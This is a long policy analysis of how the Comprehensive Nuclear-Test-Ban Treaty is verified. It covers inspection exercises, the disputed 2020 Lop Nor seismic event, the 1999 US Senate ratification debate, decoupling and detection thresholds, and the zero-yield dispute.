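American and Russian specialists tried out the procedure on paper in October 1998, at Snezhinsk in Russia. Each side invented a secret test for the other to find. The American team's seismometers recorded 84 events in two days, nearly all of them local noise picked up by only one station. The team found the test by concentrating on events that several stations recorded. The Russian team laid out 30 stations on a grid and quickly detected aftershocks, but the stations were too far apart to locate them well. It found argon-37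 by day 21, and it too located the test.

A larger exercise in 2008, at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, used real equipment and made the inspectors negotiate for access, but it did not follow the timetable of a real inspection. It showed that the CTBTO needed better communications, gas sampling and underground surveying. The CTBTO chose Namibia to host its 2026 exercise, where it planned to test instruments for finding cavities and damaged rock. These exercises can show whether the methods work, but each host has agreed to take part, and a government that had really tested would have months to obstruct the inspectors.

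### Would the council ever vote for one?

Some critics, citing experience with other treaties, doubt that a state could win 30 votes. Members might demand so much evidence that the Council never approved an inspection. The 2002 National Academies panel replied that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating even if none takes place, and that an innocent state could use one to clear its name. The 2012 committee agreed and added that if the United States had enough evidence to request an inspection, it would probably already know whether a nuclear explosion had taken place.

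The prospect of an inspection deters a state from testing only if that state thinks the Council might approve one. A state with many allies on the Council might feel fairly safe, but it would have to predict the votes before knowing what evidence its test would leave. The committee's last point also helps only the United States. Other governments would still need evidence they could examine, which an inspection could provide.

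The 2020 case would have been difficult for the Council. The public evidence was faint signals at one station. The two published points are 59 kilometres apart, so no permitted search area could have included both, and an area around either would have left out the test site. If the source was a fully coupled explosion of 20 tons, the inspectors would probably have found nothing. Inspections should work for a decoupled explosion of several hundred tons, although it might have left fewer aftershocks because decoupling reduces the damage to the rock.

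Timing would have mattered even more, because the United States made its accusation 2,055 days after the event, or about 59 half-lives of argon-37. Inspectors arriving in 2026 would have had to find a cavity, old equipment or longer-lived radioactive material underground instead.

### Openness at test sites

Governments can open their test sites to each other without waiting for the treaty. They would do so mainly to address concerns about tests of up to about a ton, which are too small for the network or most inspections to detect. Instruments placed permanently at a site would greatly lower the detection threshold there. The National Research Council committee wanted the United States to pursue such agreements first with Russia and China, which it thought could learn the most from very small tests.

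American scientists have tried the method at their own site during a subcritical experiment, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The experiment used only a few kilograms of explosive, but seismometers about a kilometre away detected it easily. Radiation sensors close to the explosion found no release of xenon or other radioactivity. Repeated, such measurements could give foreign observers some confidence that a country's experiments complied with the treaty, without revealing weapon designs.

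Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to Lop Nor, Novaya Zemlya and the Nevada site. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in the late 1980s, when they jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. More recently, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

Announcing large chemical explosions can also prevent misunderstandings. The United States announced its September 2026 explosion in Nevada the same day (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). Osugi suggests that such notice might have prevented the suspicions about the 2020 event. But the treaty's voluntary notices cover explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a fully coupled blast matching the Lop Nor signal would have been far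 smaller.

Visits and instruments at known sites cannot rule out tests elsewhere or explain a past event. Data from closer stations would be more useful for the 2020 events. Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have such data, since the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders. The American government has also complained that China blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. If China still has its records from 22 June 2020 and releases them, seismologists could probably locate the two events and perhaps determine whether either was an explosion.

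## The 1999 Senate argument over how sensitive verification must be

The dispute over Lop Nor concerns signals too weak for the treaty's monitoring network to identify. US senators had argued about such gaps in October 1999, before voting on whether to ratify the treaty. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for ratification, short of the 67 needed for a two-thirds majority. Another 51 voted against, and one answered "present".

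### Two weeks in October

President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up. Helms called the treaty "scarcely more than a sham" as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Medalia (2015), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Democrats pressed for a vote during the summer of 1999. On 30 September, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, abruptly offered to hold one a week later. The Democrats negotiated a few extra days and accepted.

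The agreement allowed 14 hours of debate and one amendment from each party leader. At the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), the Democratic senator Carl Levin complained that this left no room for the conditions that senators had used to improve earlier treaties. The opponents were also better prepared. In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000), the seismologist Lynn Sykes wrote that two Republican senators and their staffs had secretly compiled briefing books for months, while the White House had put no senior official in charge of winning votes.

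The Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October shows that the two parties later disagreed about whether the Senate had rushed. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, counted one day of Foreign Relations hearings, against 14 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 23 for the 1988 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Helms counted seven hearings in three committees and 22 scheduled hours of floor debate, four hours more than the chemical weapons treaty had received. Committee work matters more than floor time for verification, and there was little of it. The Intelligence Committee held one two-hour hearing and wrote no report.

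Supporters soon realised they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement, and more than half the senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate had set the timetable by unanimous consent, so a single objection could block any change, and several senators objected. The last attempt at a compromise failed on the day of the vote, according to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), a State Department news report.

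### What the senators heard about detection

On 3 October the *Washington Post* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. According to the article, the agency could not tell whether two Russian activities at Novaya Zemlya in September had been nuclear explosions.

Two days later the Armed Services Committee questioned intelligence and weapons specialists behind closed doors. John Warner, its Republican chairman, told the Senate that much of their evidence was new, according to the Congressional Record for 6 October 1999. The intelligence agencies had decided to revise their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty, but the revision would take until the end of the year or longer, so the senators voted without it.

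The two leaders of the Intelligence Committee drew opposite conclusions from the secret briefings. Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman, said the United States could not monitor the treaty with the confidence the Senate should demand. Bob Kerrey, the Democratic vice chairman, said it could catch any test that threatened American security. Since both men had access to the same intelligence, much of their disagreement was probably about how sensitive monitoring had to be rather than what it could detect.

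On 6 October the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America published a joint statement they had been preparing for a year. They considered hidden tests credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. They added that no country could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests, even small ones. But Sykes reports that only one witness, the CIA's deputy director, testified specifically about verification, and he did so in secret. The public debate relied heavily on leaks to newspapers and on senators' summaries of evidence they could not quote.

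### Verification and the stockpile

Many opponents worried less about verification than about whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was building up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments to check that ageing weapons still work. Six former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline under a permanent ban. According to a presidential report they cited, about a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment.

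The former secretaries devoted most of their letter to the stockpile and one paragraph near the end to verification. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not mention verification in his letter opposing the treaty. Ellis (1999) reported in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* that the Armed Services hearing of 7 October also focused on the stockpile. Warner, however, put verification first among his three objections.

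The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told Levin that they could accept the treaty if the Senate wrote six safeguards into its resolution and Congress funded the stewardship programme generously. Under one safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential type of weapon. Both sides claimed the support of one director, Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories. Joseph Biden, the leading Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, listed him as a supporter, while James Inhofe, a Republican, quoted his warning about foreign cheating. Robinson had said that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it observed zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection.

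His warning connects the two objections. If the United States can maintain its weapons without testing, the harm from a rival's secret test is limited to what the rival learns. The harm is greater if American weapons become less reliable, because the test then also widens a gap that the United States has promised not to close. Senators who doubted that the stockpile would stay reliable therefore had reason to demand stricter verification, but those who were sure that the weapons needed tests would have opposed even a perfectly verifiable ban.

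Later experience has weakened the stockpile objection. According to Corden, the 2012 National Research Council committee judged that the United States could extend its weapons' lives without nuclear tests, as long as it kept paying for the necessary staff and facilities. In 1999 this was still a forecast, and the main simulation tools were about ten years from completion.

### Adequate, effective or perfect

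In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification. *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, linked this standard to the belief that a small secret gain makes no military difference when both sides have large arsenals. Conservative critics rejected that belief. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave the SS-25 missile as an example.

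The Reagan administration preferred the term "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, one of its chief arms control advisers, gave the best-known definition in 1988, during the hearings on the intermediate-range missile treaty. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Nitze supported the test ban treaty in 1999.

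The words "adequate" and "effective" differ less in meaning than their history suggests. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines adequacy in almost the same terms that Nitze used for effectiveness. Both standards depend on which violations count as militarily significant and how long a response would take.

Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, began his speech of 8 October 1999, printed in that day's Congressional Record, with a standard close to Nitze's. He then broadened it by counting as militarily significant any test that gives a country information for maintaining its weapons or developing better ones. Almost any nuclear experiment provides some such information, so Kyl's version of effective verification comes close to requiring detection down to zero yield. Shelby made that demand openly when he said he was not confident that the United States could detect "any and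 all nuclear explosions" the treaty banned.

The table sets these standards beside the Clinton administration's own monitoring goal, which Sykes quotes from a 1999 statement by an American official.

| Standard | What monitoring must be able to detect |
|---|---|
| "Adequate" verification, 1960s and 1970s | Cheating large enough to affect the military balance |
| "Effective" verification, Nitze | A militarily significant violation, in time to deny its benefit |
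| Clinton administration's goal | Hidden tests of about a few kilotons across broad areas of the world |
| "Effective" verification, Kyl | Any test that helps a country maintain or improve its weapons |
| Zero, Shelby | Every nuclear explosion |

Serious arguments support the strictest standard. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that a ban nobody can check may tempt others to cheat, and that false confidence in it may discourage a country from finding better ways to address the threat. In *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, Spring and Dodge (2013) applied the zero standard to the IMS and called the network useful but insufficient.

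However, no distant sensor can meet this standard. Kyl himself pointed out that a hydronuclear test, a weapon experiment with a tiny nuclear yield, can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told the Senate that verifying a zero-yield ban from afar was close to impossible and might be completely impossible. He was probably right, but his objection applies to every zero-yield ban, however good its monitoring network.

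The standard for effective verification has also risen as the technology has improved. Corden observes that assessments have required detecting smaller and smaller signals over the decades, which he attributes to growing concern about what a cheater might learn from very small tests.

### The opponents' argument

Kyl made one of the fullest cases against the treaty. Combined with the former defence secretaries' letter and Robinson's testimony, the argument about verification runs as follows:

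1. The Senate should approve a ban only if the United States can detect militarily significant cheating with high confidence.
2. Tests below one kiloton can be militarily significant.
3. The United States cannot reliably detect such tests, and decoupling can hide larger ones.
4. Russia and China may well cheat, while the United States will not.
5. The treaty would therefore restrain the United States more than its rivals, so the Senate should reject it.

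Most supporters accepted the first premise. The second depends on what a cheater could learn from a small test, and Kyl gave it only limited support. He said that American designers had generally proved new designs with tests between 1 and 10 kilotons. He also pointed out that a simple bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needs no test. That is a reason to doubt that the treaty would stop a new nuclear state, but better detection would not solve the problem.

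The third premise is true of very small explosions. Kyl also calculated the effect of decoupling correctly, but he was inconsistent about how hard decoupling would be. He called hiding a test "a very simple task" for Russia, China or others, and later in the same speech he called evasion "expensive and complex", though cheap compared with a weapons programme.

The public evidence for the fourth premise consisted mostly of press reports about suspicious activity. Shelby had a stronger point about Russia's interpretation of the treaty. He cited public statements by a senior Russian atomic energy official as evidence that Russia intended to continue hydronuclear tests and did not consider them banned. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so two governments could know exactly what happened in an experiment and still disagree about whether it was legal.

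The conclusion also requires comparing the treaty with what would happen without it. The United States had already stopped testing, and the Republicans who voted against the treaty generally wanted the moratorium to continue, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). Rejecting the treaty therefore did not remove the imbalance that Robinson feared. It kept the United States free to resume testing, which mattered to anyone who doubted the stockpile, but it did not make foreign tests easier to detect.

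### Sykes's reply

Sykes had worked on test monitoring for more than 30 years and supported the treaty. In the spring of 2000 he answered the technical claims that he said nobody had challenged during the debate.

Lott made the most dramatic claim, that a 70-kiloton test could look like a one-kiloton test and so escape detection by the monitoring system. Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test. Sykes called these claims hugely exaggerated, and later evidence clearly supports him. Even in a region like Nevada, an explosion that looks like one kiloton has a magnitude of 4.05, above the National Research Council's worldwide detection threshold of 3.8. Lott's test would therefore be detectable even with perfect decoupling, which would require a cavity about 200 metres across.

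The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter made such claims in about 1960, when they said that a large cavity could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton. They also told Congress that lining the cavity with heat-absorbing material could raise the decoupling factor to 2,000. Small American nuclear explosions showed that the lining did not work, and scientists later lowered the estimate for an unlined cavity from 300 to 70.

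Lott also quoted Larry Turnbull, a senior intelligence scientist, who considered decoupling credible for many countries, in hard rock as well as salt. Turnbull had used a chart by William Leith of the US Geological Survey, which gave the sizes of the world's large underground spaces in "Liberties". One Liberty was a cavity big enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. A cavity of that size in salt, 820 metres deep, would fully decouple a 5-kiloton explosion. The chart seemed to show that existing cavities in hard rock could hide explosions of up to 15 kilotons.

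Sykes replied that the chart did not account for depth. A shallower cavity has less rock above it to hold in the gas, so it must be larger. At half the depth, the same explosion needs twice the volume. The deepest large caverns on Leith's list for which Sykes had figures were less than 350 metres down, and he calculated that they could fully decouple only about 1.5 kilotons. Their irregular shapes and cracked walls would probably still let radioactive gas escape. He concluded that hidden tests in hard rock would have to stay below a kiloton.

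The expert panels of 2002 and 2012 estimated limits for hidden tests that were much closer to Sykes's than to Turnbull's. Their agreement with Sykes was informed, but it offers limited independent confirmation because nobody had carried out a new nuclear decoupling test. The panels reinterpreted the same few explosions and gave more weight to improved regional monitoring.

For Russia's salt deposits, Sykes estimated that monitors could detect a fully decoupled explosion of 2 to 3 kilotons if the decoupling factor was 70, or 0.4 to 0.7 kilotons if it was 20. He considered 20 more realistic for the high frequencies that nearby stations record. The higher estimate is fairly close to the National Research Council's later figure of 1.6 kilotons for good regional networks. The lower estimate is less certain, and the council kept the factor of 70 in its own calculations for salt.

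Sykes also investigated the suspected Russian tests of September 1999, which a *Washington Times* reporter had dated to the 8th and the 23rd. On the 23rd, Norwegian monitoring would have detected an event of magnitude 1.84 at Novaya Zemlya, but detected nothing. Sykes concluded that any explosion must have been smaller than about 1 ton if fully coupled, and was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons if fully decoupled. These limits look somewhat too low. The National Research Council's formula for the site gives about 3.5 tons fully coupled, and the Council's decoupling factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock raise that to 70–140 tons. Even these higher limits are far below a kiloton. But Sykes published no threshold for the 8th, so he ruled out a larger explosion on only one of the two dates.

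Some senators had claimed that Russia was testing in a large granite cave on Novaya Zemlya. Sykes pointed out that the test site has no granite, and that deep caves usually fill with water, which transmits the force of an explosion to the rock instead of muffling it. He was also right that the 1997 Kara Sea event was an earthquake. He wrote that the people who had misjudged that event had "undoubtedly" misinformed senators in 1999, but he offered no evidence that the same people were involved.

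Sykes made a strong case that the United States could meet the government's goal of detecting hidden tests of a few kilotons. He did not try to show that anyone could verify a ban down to zero. His article is therefore a good answer to Lott and Helms, but it does not meet Shelby's standard.

### The supporters' argument

The supporters' case draws on Kerrey, Defence Secretary William Cohen and the scientific societies:

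1. No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so the Senate should ask whether the United States can detect violations that would endanger it.
2. The United States can do so.
3. Tests too small to detect would change little.
4. A cheater could never be sure of escaping detection, and a real chance of exposure deters cheating.
5. The treaty adds stations and inspections to the monitoring that the United States would carry out anyway.
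6. The United States is therefore safer with the treaty than without it.

The first point is sound, but it does not settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Cohen's evidence for the next two was hard to check. He acknowledged that some hidden tests would escape detection, but said the United States would detect tests of the yield and number a state would need to undermine the U.S. nuclear deterrent. In the testimony Levin quoted, Cohen did not specify that yield or number. The 2002 panel's limit of 1 or 2 kilotons supports his claim if a dangerous new weapon requires larger tests.

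Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, asked how supporters could be sure that small tests would remain unimportant when technology was changing so quickly. This is a reasonable objection to a treaty of unlimited duration, because past tests are a better guide to familiar weapon designs than to new ones.

The fifth premise was only partly right. According to Spring and Dodge, supporters had argued that the monitoring network would not exist unless countries ratified the treaty. But by February 2013, 274 of the network's 337 facilities had been certified, even though the treaty was not in force and the United States had not ratified it. On-site inspections, however, still depend on the treaty's entry into force.

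Shelby doubted that the Executive Council would approve an inspection before the evidence disappeared, which is a real difficulty. He also said that the inspected country could close off areas of "up to fifty kilometers". The limit is 50 square kilometres in total, so his wording made the restriction sound much worse than it is.

He also predicted that questionable data from the international network would undercut better American evidence. The Lop Nor dispute gives his prediction some support, since China used the CTBTO's first statement to dismiss the American accusation. But the network's data also allowed outside experts to examine the claim, which they could not have done with secret American evidence.

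Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, admitted that both the stewardship programme and verification were imperfect. He asked whether the United States would be better off with the treaty or without it. This was a more useful question than whether the treaty was verifiable, because rejecting the treaty also had risks. Nitze warned that failing to ratify it would weaken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other countries had agreed to make permanent partly because the nuclear powers had promised a test ban.

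### What happens after detection?

The fourth premise, on deterrence, involves the response to a violation as well as its detection. In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection, What?", the strategist Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, argued that a government considering a violation will care less about whether others detect it than about what they do next. He concluded that a country should know before signing an agreement that it will be able and willing to respond.

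A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose that a state gains G if its test stays secret and suffers a net loss of L if others expose it, and that p is the chance of exposure. Cheating pays on average if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the loss from exposure must be more than nine times the gain from cheating to deter the state. At 50 percent, the loss only has to be larger than the gain. If exposure brings no loss, cheating is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of secrecy. A government can therefore strengthen deterrence by improving its sensors or by making punishment more likely and more severe.

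Both sides raised this problem in 1999, though it received much less attention than decoupling. Kissinger said it was unclear how the United States would respond to a violation, or what response would be meaningful. Helms argued that only real penalties would stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kerrey thought the treaty would help by making it easier to obtain sanctions from the United Nations Security Council.

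Spring and Dodge, who quote Iklé, are only partly correct in saying that the treaty does not specify what would happen to a violator. Under Article V, the member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and bring the case to the United Nations. But none of these steps is automatic, and the five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto its decisions. They include Russia and China, the countries that worried the senators most.

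North Korea has shown that detection alone may not deter a country from testing. It never signed the treaty, but the Security Council sanctioned it after its first test in 2006, and North Korea still carried out five more. It announced every test, so better monitoring could not have increased the chance of exposure. A country that depends more on foreign trade and goodwill might react differently.

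### General Shalikashvili's review

After the vote, Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the senators' objections. Shalikashvili reported in January 2001 that the treaty's benefits outweighed its risks, and he urged the Senate to reconsider it. He recommended spending more on monitoring and doing more to keep the stockpile reliable. He also proposed that the Senate and the administration jointly review the treaty every ten years, and that the president be prepared to withdraw if serious doubts remained about whether it still served American interests.

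The ten-year review was a response to the complaint that the treaty would last forever. It would have let senators regularly consider new evidence about small tests, detection and ageing weapons. It could not satisfy those who wanted verification down to zero yield. A country that reconsidered its membership every decade might also find it harder to persuade others that the ban was permanent.

Shalikashvili had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical questions, which led to its 2002 report. By then George W. Bush was president, and his administration opposed ratification but continued the moratorium on testing. In April 2009 President Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought the treaty to a vote. It had returned to the Foreign Relations Committee at the end of the Congress that rejected it, and it has remained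 there.

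## What a test below the threshold would be worth to a cheater

The Senate debate of 1999 did not settle how much a rival could gain from a test too small to detect. Whether a detection threshold of half a kiloton is good enough depends on how much a cheater could learn from smaller tests. The expert panels of 2002 and 2012 both examined what a state could learn from hidden tests of different yields.

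### What a state could learn at each yield

The panels distinguished between experienced and inexperienced testers. Russia and China have data from past explosions that help them design a small test and interpret the result, while a newcomer has little or no such data. The table summarises the 2012 assessment by the National Research Council committee. An experienced state could also do everything in the newcomer's column.

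| Yield | Can a state hide it? | What a newcomer could gain | What an experienced state could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Practice with weapon experiments | Safety checks, answers to some questions about existing weapons |
| 1 to 100 tons | Perhaps, depending heavily on the place | Safety checks, modest work on simple designs | New weapons of very low yield |
| 100 tons to 1 kt | Probably not, unless it conceals the test | Better versions of simple designs | Confidence in some untested designs, checks on computer models |
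| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely | First steps towards advanced weapons | Full tests of some new designs, including small hydrogen bombs |
| Above 10 kt | No | Eventually, powerful modern weapons | New types of strategic weapon |

A first, crude bomb does not appear in the table because a state with enough nuclear material can build one without testing it. The National Academy of Sciences panel cited South Africa, which built six weapons without a nuclear test. Even a perfect monitoring network would not prevent a state from doing this. Tests matter more when a state then wants weapons that are lighter, more powerful and use less scarce nuclear material. The panel believed that a newcomer would need repeated tests well above a kiloton to make the largest improvements.

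### Where the two curves cross

Both the value of a test and the chance of detection rise with yield. A cheater therefore needs a yield large enough to be useful but small enough to hide. The 2012 committee assumed that a cheater would accept at most a 10 percent chance of detection, which corresponds to these yields:

| Monitoring | Fully coupled | In a hard-rock cavity | In a salt cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
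| Good regional networks | 6 tons | 100 to 200 tons | 400 tons |
| IMS in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 40 tons | 0.7 to 1.4 kt | 2.5 kt |
| IMS elsewhere | 90 tons | 1.8 to 3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |

The figures for cavities cover only seismic detection and apply only if decoupling works as planned. After allowing for other ways a cheater could be caught, the 2002 panel put the practical limit at 1 or 2 kilotons, and the 2012 committee put it below 1 kiloton for the continents in the second row.

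Tests useful enough for developing new strategic weapons would have a high chance of being detected. The committee found that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could rely on a weapon outside the range of their past designs. Only a near-perfect cavity far from good stations might hide even one such test from seismic detection.

An experienced state could develop a very small weapon, with a yield of tens of tons, using tests that the IMS would probably miss. By testing in a cavity, it could go up to several hundred tons. The CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes for identification is near the top of this range but does not allow for concealment. In a hard-rock cavity, a 500-ton explosion would look like one of about 12 to 25 tons, which the IMS would probably not detect.

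The threshold therefore gives much better protection against new strategic weapons than against small battlefield ones.

### Those who can hide a test and those who need one

The 2002 panel concluded that the countries best able to hide a test would gain little from it. Russia already had thousands of weapons and a wide choice of tested designs. Secret tests might give it new tactical weapons, but the panel did not expect these to significantly change the threat to the United States. China could substantially enlarge its forces with designs it had already tested. The panel thought that if either country tested secretly just to keep its old weapons reliable, this might be less dangerous than alternatives such as building more weapons to compensate for doubts about the old ones.

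States new to nuclear testing have more to learn from tests but are less able to hide them. They lack experience in building cavities that do not leak, and keeping the yield low takes considerable design skill. They could start with a tiny explosion and increase the yield step by step, but each test would use scarce nuclear material and create another chance of detection. The panel expected that an inexperienced state would keep its tests to 100 tons or less if it wanted a much lower risk of detection, and the benefits of tests that small are modest.

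The size of test a country could hide also depends on its geology. North Korea has no suitable salt, and the panel thought that a somewhat strengthened network could detect even a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test there. Iran has salt deposits, frequent earthquakes and rock that weakens seismic waves, so it might be able to hide a test of 1 or 2 kilotons from seismic stations. The panel expected such tests to improve a first-generation weapon only moderately.

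The record since then supports the technical argument but also shows its limits. North Korea reached yields above 100 kilotons by testing openly and accepting the consequences. India and Pakistan also developed militarily significant weapons with a few tests they did not try to hide. If a newcomer cannot hide a useful test, other states are safer only if the risk of exposure deters it from testing. The 2012 committee also noted that one successful test might be enough for a state that wanted to confirm a single design, and such a state might accept a risk that would be too high for a long programme.

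The panels also judged significance narrowly, mainly by whether hidden tests would increase the threat to the United States or force it to resume testing. The 2012 committee acknowledged that new Russian tactical weapons could threaten American allies near Russia's borders, but said that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from past designs without testing, and that the United States could also respond without testing. This is a good reason to doubt that a hidden test would be decisive, but a country bordering Russia might still consider one militarily significant.

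### The critics' reply

Critics of the treaty say even small tests can help a state develop new weapons. The 2012 committee partly agreed, listing confidence in some untested designs among the possible gains for an experienced state from tests with yields between 100 tons and 1 kiloton. According to Medalia, opponents also argue that new threats require new weapons, which must be tested.

The argument is strongest for China. The panels put China in the same category as Russia, although China had conducted 45 tests and the Soviet Union 715. A February 2026 report on Oregon Public Broadcasting's website suggested that this short record might partly explain China's interest in larger tests. A country with fewer past explosions might learn more from each new one, especially if it used the results to check modern computer models. The 2012 committee found it unclear how China would use low-yield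 tests.

However, China's growing arsenal is weak evidence that it has gained much from secret testing. The 2002 panel predicted that China could expand its forces greatly without new warhead designs, so one would expect the expansion whether or not China has tested.

A series of tests is also worth more than a single one. The 2012 committee replied that repetition makes cheating riskier, but its calculation gave each test the same 10 percent risk of detection, however long the series. A cheater can offset much of the seismic risk by making each explosion smaller. To have a 90 percent chance of hiding six tests, it needs a 98.3 percent chance of hiding each one:

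0.983⁶ ≈ 0.90

In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the IMS has a 10 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.0 and a 90 percent chance at magnitude 3.4. If the probability follows a normal distribution, the chance falls to 1.7 percent at about magnitude 2.87. To lower the chance of detection from 10 percent to 1.7 percent, the cheater would have to reduce each fully coupled explosion by only a quarter, from about 35 tons to 26 tons.

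The committee's calculation therefore overstates how much seismic monitoring alone discourages a series of tests. Using smaller explosions reduces the other risks of exposure less than it reduces the risk of seismic detection, because each test can still leak gas or involve someone who talks. A cheater also learns less from smaller tests, and no number of 26-ton tests would replace the multi-kiloton tests needed to develop a new strategic weapon.

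Finally, critics argue that one-sided restraint hurts the country that practices it, even if each foreign test is small. The 2002 panel answered that secret Russian or Chinese tests to keep old weapons reliable would directly threaten the United States only if it could not maintain its own weapons without testing, and the panel judged that it could maintain them. This addresses the fear of a failing stockpile better than it addresses the wider complaint about fairness. A government that keeps a promise while its rivals break it may lose trust in other agreements, even if the rivals gain little from their tests.

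### The dispute over zero yield

The smallest tests raise a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Governments agree that it permits subcritical experiments, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. The dispute is over experiments that release very little energy but are supercritical, meaning that the chain reaction grows from one generation of splitting atoms to the next.

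Specialists call many of these tests "hydronuclear", but they have set different yield limits for the term. The United States historically used it for tests with a nuclear yield below the equivalent of 2 kilograms of explosive, while Russia's limit was 100 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything below one ton as a laboratory experiment and left such experiments out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests.

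The United States once made a similar distinction when President Dwight Eisenhower ruled that hydronuclear tests were not nuclear weapon tests. American laboratories carried out 46 of them during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, to investigate safety problems in weapons already in production. The largest released nuclear energy equivalent to less than 5 grams of explosive. Soviet and Russian scientists conducted about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990 and made them a more regular part of weapon development.

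The United States now holds that the treaty allows no such experiment. A 2011 State Department fact sheet listed public statements by the five recognised nuclear powers and concluded that all parties to the negotiations had understood the treaty to ban any nuclear yield. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five powers share this understanding. The 2012 committee was less certain, noting some dispute over whether Russia considered very small hydronuclear tests compliant. If the fact sheet is right, the disagreement is mainly about what happened at the test sites rather than what the treaty means.

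No distant sensor can settle it. By the committee's formula for Novaya Zemlya, a nuclear yield of 100 kilograms, fully coupled, has a magnitude of:

mb = 4.30 + log₁₀(0.0001) = 0.3

The formula is only a rough guide at this size, but the waves would be about 50 to 160 times too small for even that site's excellent monitoring to detect. A strong steel vessel could contain the experiment. The committee warned that even permanent instruments nearby might have trouble telling it apart from a permitted subcritical experiment.

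These tests also seem to be worth the least. The committee could not identify any significant advantage for a state testing below one ton, and leaders of the American weapons laboratories told it they would rather spend the money on simulations and other experiments. Russia might value them more because it has more experience with them. The committee thought such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities.

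### Charges and denials since 2019

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. In June his agency dropped the "probably" and said the United States had assessed that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Russia denied the charge.

The State Department publishes its findings on such questions in an annual compliance report. The report needs the agreement of the intelligence agencies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019). The 2020 report found that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, contrary to the American standard. On China, it said only that activity at Lop Nor and a lack of openness raised concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays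 the Blame Game* criticised the report for offering little evidence for its accusations in general.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno made the charge against China definite, accusing it of conducting a test in June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Tests of that size would be far more useful than hydronuclear ones. The 2012 committee judged that they could help an experienced state check its computer models and gain confidence in some untested designs, but not develop a new strategic weapon.

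PISM (2026) inferred that American officials had high confidence in their sources, because members of Congress with access to assessments dating from the Biden administration had not disputed them. The inference is weak, since people with access to secret intelligence may have many reasons not to dispute it in public. China's disarmament ambassador, Jian Shen, called the accusation "completely unfounded", according to WTOP.

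The charges differ in the size of the alleged tests and in the evidence available to outsiders. Governments without access to American intelligence cannot check the claim that Russia conducted very small tests. They can examine the seismic signals from June 2020, but cannot tell from them whether an explosion took place.

### American testing policy since October 2025

Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) recounts press reports that the first Trump administration debated resuming nuclear testing in 2020 to gain leverage in arms control talks with Russia and China. The administration did not carry out a test.

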